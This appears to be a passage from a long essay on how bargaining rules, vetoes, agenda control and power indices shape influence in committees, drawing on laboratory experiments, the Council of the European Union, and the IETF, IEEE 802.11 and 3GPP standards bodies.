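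In another version, the chance of proposing was proportional to votes. The person with 9 votes proposed one time in eleven, but the model predicts that the other two will include that person in 90 per cent of their coalitions, so the expected share is still $\tfrac1{11}\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot0.9\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. Experienced players with 45 votes included the person with 9 in 77 per cent of their proposals, and the other large holder in 47 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because some proposals included everyone.) They favoured the person with 9 votes, as predicted, but there were too few participants to tell statistically whether the rate differed from the predicted 90 per cent.

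These results are hard to reconcile with parliamentary negotiations, which typically give parties payoffs in proportion to their votes, according to Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*. Frechette and colleagues ran the usual regression on their own data, comparing players' shares of the money with their shares of the coalition's votes, and found a strong relationship, with a coefficient of 0.37 for newcomers. They then simulated 198 games in which every player followed the Baron-Ferejohn strategy exactly, and got a coefficient of 0.40, even though extra votes had no bargaining value of their own in the simulation. Players with more votes did better in the winning coalitions because they proposed more often. A correlation between votes and results on a real committee could arise in the same way, if the members with the most votes also write most of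 the drafts.

Some people seem to mistake having more votes for having more power. Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017), in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, reported "strong evidence" of this from experiments with groups of five. In the journal version, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) put more weight on learning, because the early effects of unequal votes shrank or disappeared with experience.

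Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, pooled data from Baron-Ferejohn experiments published up to 2018 and found the illusion in groups of three. Proposers with more votes asked for more, and would need about 21 games to stop, based on a linear projection. Voters with more votes were also less willing to accept a given offer, and showed no clear sign of learning. A committee that meets a few times a year may never get that much practice, so a purely nominal advantage could last.

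### Votes that carry a veto

Extra votes are worth much more if they give one member a veto. Take three members with equal chances of proposing, and suppose a proposal needs the veto holder and one other. The other two divide what the veto holder doesn't get, so if the veto holder expects $e$, each of them expects $(1-e)/2$. When the veto holder proposes, one of them has to receive $d(1-e)/2$. When one of them proposes, the veto holder has to receive $de$. Therefore

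$$e=\frac13\left(1-\frac{d(1-e)}{2}\right)+\frac23\,de,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{2-d}{6-5d}$$

The veto holder expects 84 per cent of the sum if it shrinks by 5 per cent after each failure to agree, but only 43 per cent if it shrinks by half. As the shrinkage approaches zero, the veto holder's share approaches the whole sum. This is consistent with *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter 2014, first published in 1996), which proved that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium.

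Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested both costs of delay with 150 participants, some of them in comparison groups without a veto. With the 5 per cent cost, the model predicts that veto holders get 92 per cent when they propose and 80 per cent when someone else does. Baranski and Morton report observed averages of 62 and 52 per cent, counting only agreements that left one member out. Veto holders who only responded to a proposal therefore did about as well as ordinary proposers in the experiments without vetoes, and veto holders who also proposed did better. Kagel and colleagues found that committees with a veto holder took longer to agree, and that members without a veto were more willing to compromise.

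In a related experiment, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2010) removed one member's veto by adding a fourth member with few votes, which allowed the weaker members to pass proposals without the former veto holder. As the theory predicts, the former veto holder's average payoff fell, and the original weak members earned more even though their share of the votes had gone down.

In the model, the value of a veto depends on the right to propose. If veto holders can never propose and delay makes an agreement worth less to them, the equation for their expected share becomes $e=de$, so $e$ is zero. The other members can offer them nothing, because blocking that offer only leads to another like it. This result assumes that continued failure to agree is bad for the veto holder. A safety reviewer who prefers no release to a risky one has less reason to fear failure, and can get something from a veto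 alone.

### Why proposers take less than predicted

Baranski and Morton's pooled data show a large gap between prediction and behaviour. These are the average shares that proposers asked for in the first round, after participants had already played five games:

| Members | Discount factor | Could members talk first? | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 83% | 50% |
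| 3 | 1 | No | 67% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 68% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | No | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 79% | 26% |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 67% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 68% | 56% |

The figure for seven members comes from only 28 people in one study, but the gap is also large in the smaller groups. Baranski and Morton estimated coefficients of −0.11 for the discount factor and 0.14 for group size, where perfect agreement with the theory would give 1 for both. Other predictions did better, as about 62 per cent of proposals gave a meaningful share only to the minimum number of people needed to pass them, and 85 per cent of first proposals succeeded. The 2020 paper concludes that the data give little support to the predicted proposer's share, while the published version, Baranski and Morton (2021), describes the outcomes as qualitatively in line with the theory. Both descriptions are fair, because the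 theory correctly predicts who has the advantage but not how large it is.

Generosity doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. In the experiments by Frechette and colleagues, people voted almost entirely according to their own share and largely ignored the person who got nothing. But they rejected at least 97 per cent of offers below a third, and rejected offers between a third and a half often enough to make low offers risky. Given how people voted, a proposer in the games without a cost of delay would have earned most by offering between 45 and 50 per cent, close to what proposers offered.

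When delay halved the sum, voters accepted somewhat less, and proposers slowly learned this. In the last three games, experienced proposers asked for 61 per cent on average, compared with 55 per cent when delay did not reduce the sum. The model predicts a rise of nearly 17 percentage points, but voters remained reluctant to take much less than a third.

Refusing a low offer can also be sensible, because players retaliate against proposers whose offers fail. The stationary equilibrium assumes they don't. Frechette and colleagues detected no retaliation in their own sample, but it is clear in the pooled data. After a failed proposal in a group of three, the other two offered the failed proposer 17 per cent on average and each other about 32 per cent. In groups of three, people who turned down an offer that included them did better in the next round about 70 per cent of the time, compared with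 only about a third of the time in groups of five. Proposers who expect retaliation therefore have a good reason to ask for less.

Talking beforehand brought proposers much closer to the prediction. Transcripts show proposers playing voters off against each other, and voters asking proposers to leave somebody else out. But the grudges remained, so the better fit doesn't mean people had begun to follow the model's strategy.

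Even a proposer who takes only half gets twice what each of the other two members can expect. If the proposer's partner gets the other half, each non-proposer has an even chance of getting half or nothing, and so expects a quarter. Most of the proposer's advantage comes from being sure of a place in the coalition.

### Bargaining over a text

A proposer who is dividing money can give some to one member and none to another, but a pass mark in a safety standard applies to everybody, so the Oregon model is the better guide for a single question of that kind. A long text is more like a sum of money, because the drafter can include a clause that one member requires in return for support and leave out a clause that another member wants.

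The offer needed to win a member's vote also depends on what that member receives if bargaining fails. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) assigned 240 participants different payments in case bargaining broke down. According to Baranski and Morton, participants with better fallbacks voted yes less often. They received larger offers under unanimity, but under majority rule proposers more often built coalitions with people whose fallbacks were worse. By the same logic, a company that can do without a standard is in a strong position if the committee needs its consent, but in a weak one if the drafter can get enough votes from other members.

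The experiments probably understate the influence of a permanent drafter. Baranski and Morton pooled only groups whose members had equal prospects in theory, and most of those groups could not talk. Real committees talk constantly, often in private, and the same people may write the drafts for years. However, the risk of retaliation limits a drafter's influence more in real committees than in the laboratory. Laboratory groups broke up after each game, whereas a drafter who ignores a colleague on a standards committee will face that colleague again at the next meeting.

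Many committees also aim for consensus, which makes it harder to leave members out. In the three-member model, requiring consensus removes the proposer's advantage entirely if members lose nothing by waiting, but in practice it also delays agreement. Miller and Vanberg (2015), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that first proposals failed more often under unanimity and in larger groups.

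Allowing amendments may also limit the drafter's power. Baron and Ferejohn predicted that it would reduce the proposer's advantage, as Squintani notes in *Models of Elections*. In an experiment with 40 participants, Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) found that amendments led to more equal divisions but also to longer delays. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked the theory and concluded that, in the class of equilibria they studied, delays tend to be longer and results less equal than Baron and Ferejohn had thought.

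## The Council of the European Union: a dispute over how to measure influence

Under almost every procedure in the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose legislation, but it has no vote on it. Ministers from the member states vote on the proposals in the Council of the European Union, and the elected European Parliament's powers vary with the procedure.

The ministers' votes have unequal weight. In 1995 the Council had 87 votes, from ten each for France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom down to two for Luxembourg, and a *qualified majority* required 62. Today it generally requires at least 55 per cent of the member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Petróczy and Csató (2026) calculate in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* that only 13.2 per cent of all possible coalitions can pass a proposal. Because the weights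 are unequal, researchers have applied power indices to the Council since the 1970s, when Steven Brams and Paul Affuso showed that Luxembourg had been a dummy in the Council of the EU's predecessor.

### The case against power indices

In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), the political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis argued that these calculations are almost no guide to who influences EU law. They first objected that the indices ignore what governments want. Suppose seven governments with one vote each stand in order on a line from less to more European integration, and five votes pass a law. There are 21 possible coalitions of five, and the usual indices give every government the same power. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 will never pass a law against the wishes of government 5, because anything they all prefer to the default suits government 5 as well. Garrett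 and Tsebelis kept only the three coalitions without gaps (1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7) and counted how often each government belonged to one. By this count, each of the three governments in the middle had three times the power of either government at the ends. Britain and Germany had ten votes each, but Britain was often isolated, so they thought the indices overrated its power.

Felsenthal and Machover replied that the no votes must also fit the governments' preferences. If each government votes for whichever is closer to its ideal point, the proposal or the default, all the yes votes lie on one side of a dividing point. That rules out the coalition of governments 2 to 6, which has opponents at both ends. The remaining coalitions are 1 to 5, for a move towards less integration, and 3 to 7, for a move towards more, so the proposer's choice of direction decides which one forms. The correction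 weakens Garrett and Tsebelis's count but supports their other criticism, that the indices leave out control of the agenda.

Under the EU's consultation procedure, the Council could accept a Commission proposal by qualified majority but could amend it only unanimously. If the seven governments are at 1 to 7 on a scale of integration, with the default at 1 and the Commission wanting more integration than any of them, government 3 is the pivotal voter. By the formula from the Oregon school budgets, the Commission can get $2\times3-1=5$, which government 3 likes no better than the default. If acceptance also requires unanimity, government 1 can block any change, and the Commission loses its advantage because amending its proposal is as easy as accepting it. According to Garrett and Tsebelis, the Commission had little gatekeeping power under either rule because it had to make a proposal when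 the Council asked for one.

Their best example is a technical standard. In 1989 the Parliament wanted exhaust limits for small cars as strict as those in the United States and Sweden, while the Council had settled on weaker ones. Parliamentarians warned the Commission that they would reject the whole law unless it adopted their amendments, and the Commission gave in. The Council could now pass the strict text by qualified majority, change it unanimously or let the law lapse. It could not change the text because at least three governments agreed with the Parliament, and letting the law lapse would have left carmakers with a divided market and no settled standard. A reluctant majority passed the text, which may have added about £300 to the price of a small car. Garrett and Tsebelis think the result was probably stricter than even the pivotal government wanted, which nobody could have worked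 out from the voting weights.

### Judging a constitution before anyone's preferences are known

The argument peaked in a 1999 journal symposium. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, called the problems with indices "congenital". In reply, Holler and Widgrén (1999), in *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?*, compared a voting rule to an incomplete contract, which leaves future cases open, because the people who choose the rule do not know what issues will come up or what each government will want. Jan-Erik Lane and Sven Berg took a similar position. According to Felsenthal and Machover, both pairs used John Rawls's phrase to say that the indices go behind a "veil of ignorance".

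Felsenthal and Machover agreed, and added that preferences are too changeable to build into a constitution. Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing but close on another issue, and an election can replace the government a minister represents.

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, answered that not knowing which cases will arise is no basis for choosing which ones to treat as equally likely. For example, the chance of some kind of rule is two-thirds if "no rule", "a weak rule" and "a strict rule" are equally likely, but one half if the possibilities are "no rule" and "a rule".

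Garrett and Tsebelis were less convincing about blocs. They noted that four Mediterranean countries had a combined 0.322 of the Council's power if they voted separately but only 0.247 as a bloc, and asked why they would form one. Felsenthal and Machover pointed out that these were shares of a total. The bloc's chance of changing the outcome was 0.355, higher than any member could have had alone. Its share was low because forming the bloc also made other countries' votes matter more.

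Each side was right about a different question. The indices are useful for choosing weights and quotas, and can be calculated without knowing anyone's views on farming or cars. In 2023 a Franco-German working group recommended changing the thresholds to 60 per cent of states and 60 per cent of population, without examining how this would affect each country's voting power. Petróczy and Csató calculated the effect and found that the change would strongly favour small countries and make winning coalitions much rarer.

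Explaining a particular law requires knowing the actors' preferences and the procedure, as Garrett and Tsebelis said. Felsenthal and Machover objected that a power index can cover complicated procedures by combining several voting bodies into one large game. But every player in such a game can still only vote yes or no, so the index would count the Commission's power to withhold a proposal but not its power to choose the text. Napel and Widgren (2009) note that the models used by critics of such indices also had gaps, since they mostly ignored the Council's weighted voting.

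### Distance from the outcome

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt tried to satisfy both sides in 1999 with a measure that they called the strategic power index. It starts from a full description of the procedure, including who proposes. The analyst draws the default and everyone's ideal points at random, works out the outcome $x^*$ if all players pursue their own interests, and repeats this over the whole range of possibilities. If $\lambda_i$ is player $i$'s ideal point, the player's average distance from the outcome is

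$$\Delta_i=E\,|\lambda_i-x^*|$$

The index compares this with the average distance $\Delta_d$ of a dummy $d$, who has no rights in the procedure but whose ideal point varies over the same range:

$$\Psi_i=\frac{\Delta_d-\Delta_i}{\Delta_d}$$

A player who always gets exactly what they want scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

Felsenthal and Machover showed that if the proposal is also random, and the set of possible outcomes is perfectly symmetric, the index equals the Penrose-Banzhaf index $\beta_i$ times a constant:

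$$\Psi_i=\frac{R-r}{R+r}\,\beta_i$$

Here $R$ is the average distance from a voter's ideal point to the further of the two options, and $r$ is the average distance to the nearer one. With only two possible outcomes, $r$ is zero and the measures are identical. Felsenthal and Machover took this as support for both. But this equivalence holds only when nobody chooses the proposal, so it has little bearing on the Commission.

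The more serious problem is that closeness to the outcome measures success, which Barry had already distinguished from power. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2004) give the example of a group of boys who vote each afternoon on their leader's proposal for what to do, with the majority deciding. The leader's little brother joins them. He has no say, but he often likes what his brother likes, so on average he gets closer to his favourite activity than the boys who vote. The strategic power index therefore rates him above them. Steunenberg and Schmidtchen later suggested comparing each player with a separate dummy, which Napel and Widgrén say solves some of the problems.

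### How far the outcome moves

Napel and Widgrén ask instead how much the outcome would change if one player wanted something slightly different. In a particular decision, that is the derivative of the outcome with respect to the player's ideal point. Averaged over all the situations that might arise, it becomes

$$\mu_i=E\left[\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial\lambda_i}\right]$$

In the one-proposer model, the answer depends on whether the pivotal voter's consent constrains the proposer. It does when the proposer would like to go further but the voter would refuse. The outcome is then $2m-q$, and the derivative is 2 for the pivotal voter and 0 for the proposer. If the voter's consent does not constrain the proposer, the proposer gets $s$, and the derivative is 0 for the pivotal voter and 1 for the proposer. If the two want to move in opposite directions from the default, nothing passes and both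 derivatives are 0.

In the earlier safety-test example, the proposer wanted 20, the pivotal voter wanted 60, and a default of 90 led to an outcome of 30. If the voter had wanted 61, the outcome would have been 32, but if the proposer had wanted 19, it would still have been 30. The measure therefore assigns all the power to the voter, which seems odd, since the voter likes 30 no better than 90 and the proposer has done very well. This happens because the measure is based only on small changes in preferences. A larger change in the proposer's preference could have affected the outcome, since the test would have stayed at 90 if the proposer had wanted 100. Napel and Widgrén's framework also allows for larger changes, which seem more informative in a case like this.

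Averaging over many situations also helps. In Napel and Widgrén's example, a proposer needs four votes out of five, the default is 0, and everyone's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The pivotal voter is the one with the second-lowest ideal point. The need for that voter's consent constrains the proposer 37.5 per cent of the time, so the proposer's power is 0.625. Each voter has a 7.5 per cent chance of being the one who constrains the proposer, and when that happens, a shift in the voter's ideal point moves the outcome twice as far, so each voter scores 0.15. If the five agreed on a common position before voting, they would together score 0.75, somewhat more than the proposer.

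The three measures can be compared on this committee. Calculating a Penrose-Banzhaf index for the proposer requires treating the proposer as a sixth member with a veto.

| Measure | Proposer | Each voter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf index | 0.188 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Strategic power index | 0.653 | 0.092 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivity of the outcome | 0.625 | 0.150 | 4.2 |

The measures use different scales, so ratios are a better comparison than raw scores. Both newer measures attribute much more influence to the proposer than the older index does. But an onlooker with no rights who always wanted the same outcome as the proposer would also score 0.653 on the strategic power index, and zero on sensitivity.

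Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that a measure of power should not depend on preferences, because power is a general ability that a person has whatever they want. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* is a reply to them. The median voter, who gets their ideal point when proposals compete freely, illustrates the disagreement. Some theorists call that luck, but Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, call it power, because an outsider who wanted a different result would lobby the median voter first. This seems right for predicting a decision, though the voter could lose this power as soon as the others change their minds.

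### The Council against the Parliament

The same 2005 paper applies the sensitivity measure to codecision, the procedure under which the Council and the Parliament must both approve a law. Pat Cox, a former president of the Parliament, said codecision had made the Parliament "an equal partner of the Council". An ordinary power index also gives the two institutions equal power, because each can block the other.

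Napel and Widgrén modelled the last stage, in which a committee from the Council and the Parliament looks for a compromise. They assumed that the two institutions bargain equally well and that everyone's ideal points come from the same distribution. In their model, if both institutions want to move the same way from the default, they settle on the ideal point of whichever wants the smaller change. That is usually the Council, because it needed about 72 per cent of its votes, which made its pivotal member fairly cautious. The Parliament needed only a simple majority, so its pivotal member sat in the middle.

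For an EU of 25 countries, they found that a small shift in the Council's position would move the law by 54 per cent of that shift on average, while a small shift in the Parliament's position would move it by about 4 per cent. The percentages don't add up to 100 because in many cases the Council and the Parliament want opposite changes, so the default stays in place.

The size of the gap depends heavily on treating the Parliament's 732 members as independent, since the middle of 732 random positions is nearly always close to the centre. When Napel and Widgrén replaced the members with a single random player, the figures were 39 per cent for the Council and 10 per cent for the Parliament, which reduced the Council's lead from a factor of fifteen to a factor of four.

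They also found that the Council as a whole has the most influence with a quota of about 65 per cent. A higher quota makes it more cautious, which helps it against the Parliament but produces more deadlock. The Commission is not scored, because it has only an informal supporting role in the final stage. The figures therefore don't show how much the Commission gains from writing the first text, which was a large part of the original dispute.

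### Decisions without a final vote

All these measures assume a final vote, but the Council usually doesn't hold one. It reaches more than 80 per cent of its decisions without one, even on matters as controversial as trade and the budget, according to studies from 2006 and 2009 cited in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014). It tends to vote when a matter is urgent or a government wants to send a signal to its public. Otherwise, discussion continues until nobody can or will change the text.

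Anesi and Seidmann modelled this way of deciding. The committee has a working text, and proposers take turns suggesting amendments. An amendment that wins enough support becomes the new working text. Once every proposer has either declined or failed to amend the current text, that text becomes the decision.

Proposal rights are worth less here than in the bargaining games of the previous section, where a permanent proposer took everything. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, a player who never proposes can end up with all the gains from agreement, and having the right to propose can leave a player worse off. A coalition may also accept an amendment that leads to a text all its members like less than the original. These examples show that such outcomes are possible but don't estimate how often they occur. The quota still matters without a final vote, because it determines which amendments have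 enough support. But the Council holds few formal votes, and its reasons for holding them probably make them unusual, so a record of them would be a poor sample of its work.

### Three or more options

Committees often have to choose among several drafts or candidates, and then the voting method affects the members' influence as well as the result. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, give the example of a hiring committee with groups of six, five and three members and five candidates:

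| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 members | a, d, e, c, b |
| 5 members | b, c, d, e, a |
| 3 members | c, e, d, b, a |

If everyone votes honestly, candidate a wins under plurality voting, which counts only first places, and b wins a runoff between the top two. Candidate c beats each of the others in pairwise votes. Candidate d wins under the Borda count, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on. Even e could win if members may approve as many candidates as they like. Whoever picks the method can therefore pick the winner without having any extra votes.

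To measure influence, Kurz and colleagues treat all rankings as equally likely, change one player's ranking at random and check whether the winner changes. They divide the probability of this by the same probability for a dictator, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. With $m$ options, that gives

$$I_i=\frac{\Pr(\text{the winner changes})}{\big(m!-(m-1)!\big)/(m!-1)}$$

With two options, this measure is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. Any two of the three groups have a majority, so each scores 1/2. With three candidates, suppose the one with the most first places wins. If the two smaller groups share a favourite, it wins with at least eight votes. Otherwise the largest group's favourite wins. This happens two-thirds of the time, so the largest group scores 2/3, while the other two score 4/9 each. If the committee uses pairwise votes, the three groups are equal again. The group of six therefore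 gains influence when only first places count, even though its extra votes give it no advantage in a yes-or-no decision. The calculation assumes honest voting, and the smaller groups could reduce this advantage by agreeing on a candidate beforehand.

### Applying the measures to a real committee

Calculating an ordinary power index requires only the weights, the quota and the treatment of abstentions. Felsenthal and Machover point out that an abstention in the Council works as a yes under unanimity and as a no under qualified majority. The newer measures also require knowing who may propose or amend at each stage, what majority each step needs and what happens if the members fail to agree. Members may disagree about that last point; some might expect a regulator to write its own standard, for instance. As with Oregon's voters, their beliefs about it, correct or not, affect how they vote.

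The strategic power index requires each member's ideal point and the outcome for many decisions. The ideal points must predate the negotiations, because members often ask only for what they expect to get. Early position papers or confidential interviews would be better evidence than statements in the meeting. Positions on a pass mark are already numbers, but for a long text somebody has to split the dispute into separate questions and place every member's position on a scale for each.

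Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it concerns what the committee would have decided if one member had wanted something else. The closest substitute is to observe a case where one member's position changes for outside reasons while the others' positions stay the same, such as when an election brings in a new government or a company changes its product plans. With dated drafts from before and after the change, and a record of who proposed each amendment, an observer could see whether the text changed and by how much. A single case could be a coincidence, so the observer would want several, including some where a member changed position and the text stayed the same.

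## Internet, Wi-Fi and mobile phone standards: who gets text adopted

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains internet standards. IEEE 802.11, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, writes the standards for Wi-Fi, and the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the standards for mobile networks. The IETF and 3GPP publish their drafts and attendance lists, so researchers can trace who proposed a text and what happened to it, which is rarely possible in the Council of the European Union.

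### Three decision rules

Anyone may post a draft to the IETF, but it has to go through a working group to become a standard. A steering group of about twenty people, mostly long-time participants, decides which working groups may form. The chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus" rather than counting votes. The IETF doesn't formally define the term, but according to *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), it implies support from well over 51 per cent of active participants. The steering group then reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments. A lone objector has no veto, but the chair and the steering group can each stop a draft. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors revise them.

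In the 802.11 group, individual engineers hold the votes. They earn voting rights by attending three of four consecutive plenary meetings, and keep them by continuing to attend and vote. A proposal needs 75 per cent support to reach the next stage, according to Jakobs's *How People and Stakeholders Shape Standards*. A company can increase its share of the votes by sending more engineers. If it employs 26 of 100 voters and they all vote the same way, it has a veto.

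3GPP's members are organisations, mostly companies. Kirti Gupta, who worked for the chip company Qualcomm, described its procedure for setting standards in a draft paper, *The process and data behind standard setting in wireless communications* (2013). A new feature starts as a "work item", which needs at least four supporting members. Members then submit text, and anyone at the meeting may object to it. Those who submitted the text must then work with the objectors to revise it. If several attempts fail, the chair can call a vote, in which at least 71 per cent must agree. Gupta describes the members' voting rights as equal, but a company can join through several subsidiaries. The 395 members on 3GPP's list belonged to only 320 companies.

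Chairs are powerful in all three bodies. According to Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021), chairs coordinate the work, decide whether to accept technical contributions, and judge whether the group has reached consensus or should vote.

| | IETF | IEEE 802.11 | 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any individual | Individuals, who earn votes by attending | Member organisations |
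| Who writes drafts | Any participant | Mostly manufacturers' engineers | Members, with four supporters for a new feature |
| Who chooses chairs | Area directors, whom a nominating committee selects | Participants, by election | Working group members, by secret ballot |
| Who can block | The chair or the steering group | More than 25% of the voters | Any objector for a time, and more than 29% in a vote |

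The voting threshold at 3GPP favours firms that get their text into a specification early. A plenary group can approve a specification when it is about 80 per cent complete, and after that members can change it only through a formal change request. If 35 per cent of the members dislike a clause, they can keep it out of the text by forcing a vote, but once it is in, they would need 71 per cent to remove it.

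### Delay at the IETF

In 1993 about half of the IETF's participants came from the private sector, and by 2001 more than 80 per cent did. In a 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Simcoe studied whether this change slowed the work down, using data on 2,601 drafts from 1993 to 2003. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of company email domains on each working group's mailing list, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

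Commercial topics may be technically harder than academic ones, so comparing commercial and academic groups directly would be misleading. Simcoe's control group was instead the documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. These go through the same review, often in the same working groups, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average and the other documents 595. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation widened the gap by 7.8 days. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which would have added about eight months to a typical standard.

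The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days with a method that accounts for authors who give up on making a controversial draft a standard and publish it as an ordinary document instead. The delays were longest for protocols close to the user, such as application protocols, where companies were developing new products.

Simcoe explains the delay with a model in which each committee member sponsors a technology. The designs can improve from round to round. In each round, the sponsor of the best one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may include concessions such as cheaper patent licences, and everyone has to agree. A member whose own technology loses will accept a standard of quality $x$ if

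$$\pi(x,0)+\gamma b\ge\beta V$$

Here $\pi(x,0)$ is what the standard is worth to a losing member, $b$ is what the proposer gives up in a concession to that member, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of $b$ that the member gains. $V$ is the value of another round, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. Some delay is useful because the designs are improving. The committee waits too long only if winning brings private benefits and members also gain less from concessions than the proposer gives up ($\gamma<1$).

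The model requires unanimity, which is stricter than rough consensus, but it suggests how a participant with no extra votes can have more influence. A large company can offer a rival a patent licence or support on another standard, which a university researcher usually can't. In Simcoe's main comparison, an academic or non-profit author added about five months to the gap between standards and other documents. Within the same working group, the figure was about three months and could have been due to chance.

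Longer delays are evidence of conflict, but they don't show who won. Companies holding out for their own technology may not cause all of the delay. Engineers might also check a standard more carefully when their employer's products depend on it, and the control group would not remove that effect.

A chair may be able to shorten such fights. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model consensus as a war of attrition in which the side with the better proposal tends to hold out longer. They found that letting a neutral player break deadlocks can work better than waiting for one side to give in or choosing at random, even if that player doesn't know which proposal is better.

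### Allies at 3GPP

Many 3GPP members propose very little. Only 58 of more than 300 member firms supported any of the 363 work items started in 2000, according to *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005). Leading firms also belonged to dozens of outside consortia, where they could agree on a proposal before submitting it to 3GPP.

Leiponen compared 122 firms' memberships in such outside bodies in 2000 with their positions in 3GPP over the next two years. Firms with more memberships had more links to other supporters of work items, held more chairs and succeeded with a larger share of their change requests. Each additional membership was associated with about 25 per cent more chairs and vice-chairs, after controlling for firm size, patents, private alliances, industry and region. Declared essential patents, a rough indicator of relevant technology, predicted a firm's links with other supporters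 but not its success with change requests.

Leiponen warned that these data could not establish cause and effect. A firm with good engineers and a large budget may both join more consortia and write better proposals. In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Leiponen therefore followed firms over time and used two outside events, the merger of a consortium and the entry of Asian firms, which can change a firm's connections even if its engineering stays the same. Participating in consortia increased firms' contributions to new specifications, and the connections formed there made it easier to change existing specifications. An earlier version of the study also found that firms at the centre of 3GPP's committees could influence the outcome further through change requests.

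This is better evidence that connections matter, but it doesn't show how they help. Allies may vote for a weak proposal, or they may find mistakes in a draft before the meeting. In the second case connections improve the engineering, so their effect is hard to separate from that of technical quality, even in principle.

Supporting a work item also doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with its sponsor. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that firms' existing connections affected which new 3GPP committees they supported. They also found that firms were more likely to support a committee when their technology was unlike that of the firm that started it. They think firms use these committees to exchange information and get access to complementary research. A long list of supporters may therefore include several firms that joined mainly to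 learn from others.

Gupta, by contrast, found little evidence that large contributors controlled 3GPP. From 2005 to 2012, its radio groups received 183,955 contributions and approved 31 per cent of them. The ten organisations that contributed most had about the same approval rate as the rest.

Firms with equal approval rates can still have very unequal influence. If one firm submits 1,000 proposals and another submits 10, an approval rate of 30 per cent gives the first firm 300 successes and the second three. The rates also depend on what each firm chooses to submit. A firm that wins approval easily may try more ambitious proposals until its approval rate falls to everyone else's, while a weak firm may submit only safe ones.

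The other outcomes suggest influence that approval rates don't measure. The radio groups rejected only 9 per cent of contributions but postponed or never discussed 15 per cent. Lack of time surely explains some of this, but someone had to decide which documents the meeting would reach. Half of the organisations that attended never submitted anything to these groups, yet any of them could object. An objector who forces a revision may change the text considerably without being listed as an author.

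### Who becomes chair

Baron and Kanevskaia examined whether people become chairs because of their own record or their employer. They combined 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF with data on patents, authorship and chairs. From 2014 to 2017, employees of the 20 most active companies made up 52 per cent of 3GPP's attendees but held 82 per cent of the chairs. At the IETF, employees of the top five companies made up 15 per cent of the attendees and held 32 per cent of the chairs. Qualcomm and Intel were among the sponsors of Baron's research centre.

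Experience explains much of this gap. IETF chairs had written 12 published documents on average, compared with two for all attendees. When Baron and Kanevskaia compared candidates with similar records for the same vacancy, the advantage of working for a top company was no longer statistically significant at 3GPP. But at the IETF, employees of a top-five company still had about twice the odds of getting the position as similar candidates from other large participants.

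A better test follows people whose employer changes while their abilities stay much the same. Voluntary job changes are an imperfect test because a company may hire someone it expects to become a chair. Baron and Kanevskaia therefore also looked at mergers, acquisitions and spin-offs, which individual engineers seldom bring about. At the IETF, coming under a top-five company this way raised a person's chance of gaining a new chair position by about 1.6 percentage points per period, though the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The study found no such advantage at 3GPP.

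This is surprising, because companies are the members of 3GPP, while IETF participants are supposed to speak for themselves. One possible reason is that 3GPP openly treats chairs as company employees and tries to balance the posts across companies and regions. Under its 2021 rules, a group's chair and vice-chair could not come from the same region or group of companies if anyone else was available. A chair who changed employers needed the group's consent to remain chair.

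*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) reports that the Chinese company Huawei had recently become the company with the most attendees at 3GPP, IEEE 802.11 and the IETF. Like other large companies, Huawei held more than its share of chairs, but Chinese participants as a whole held less than theirs. US officials have warned that such positions could help Chinese companies shape standards. Counts of attendees and chairs cannot show whether they do, because a company whose employee chairs a group may not get any text adopted that the group would otherwise have refused.

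### Votes and speeches

Jakobs sent a questionnaire with 16 open-ended questions to people who had important roles in developing the 802.11 (Wi-Fi) standards. Most replied that engineers normally backed their employer's proposals. One remembered someone who had successfully argued against their own company and then lost or left their job.

Another respondent described a committee deadlocked between two companies' technologies until the larger company bought the smaller one. The same people stayed on the committee, but the smaller company's engineers now voted with their new employer. This is close to the kind of case needed for a sensitivity measure, but it is only one person's recollection.

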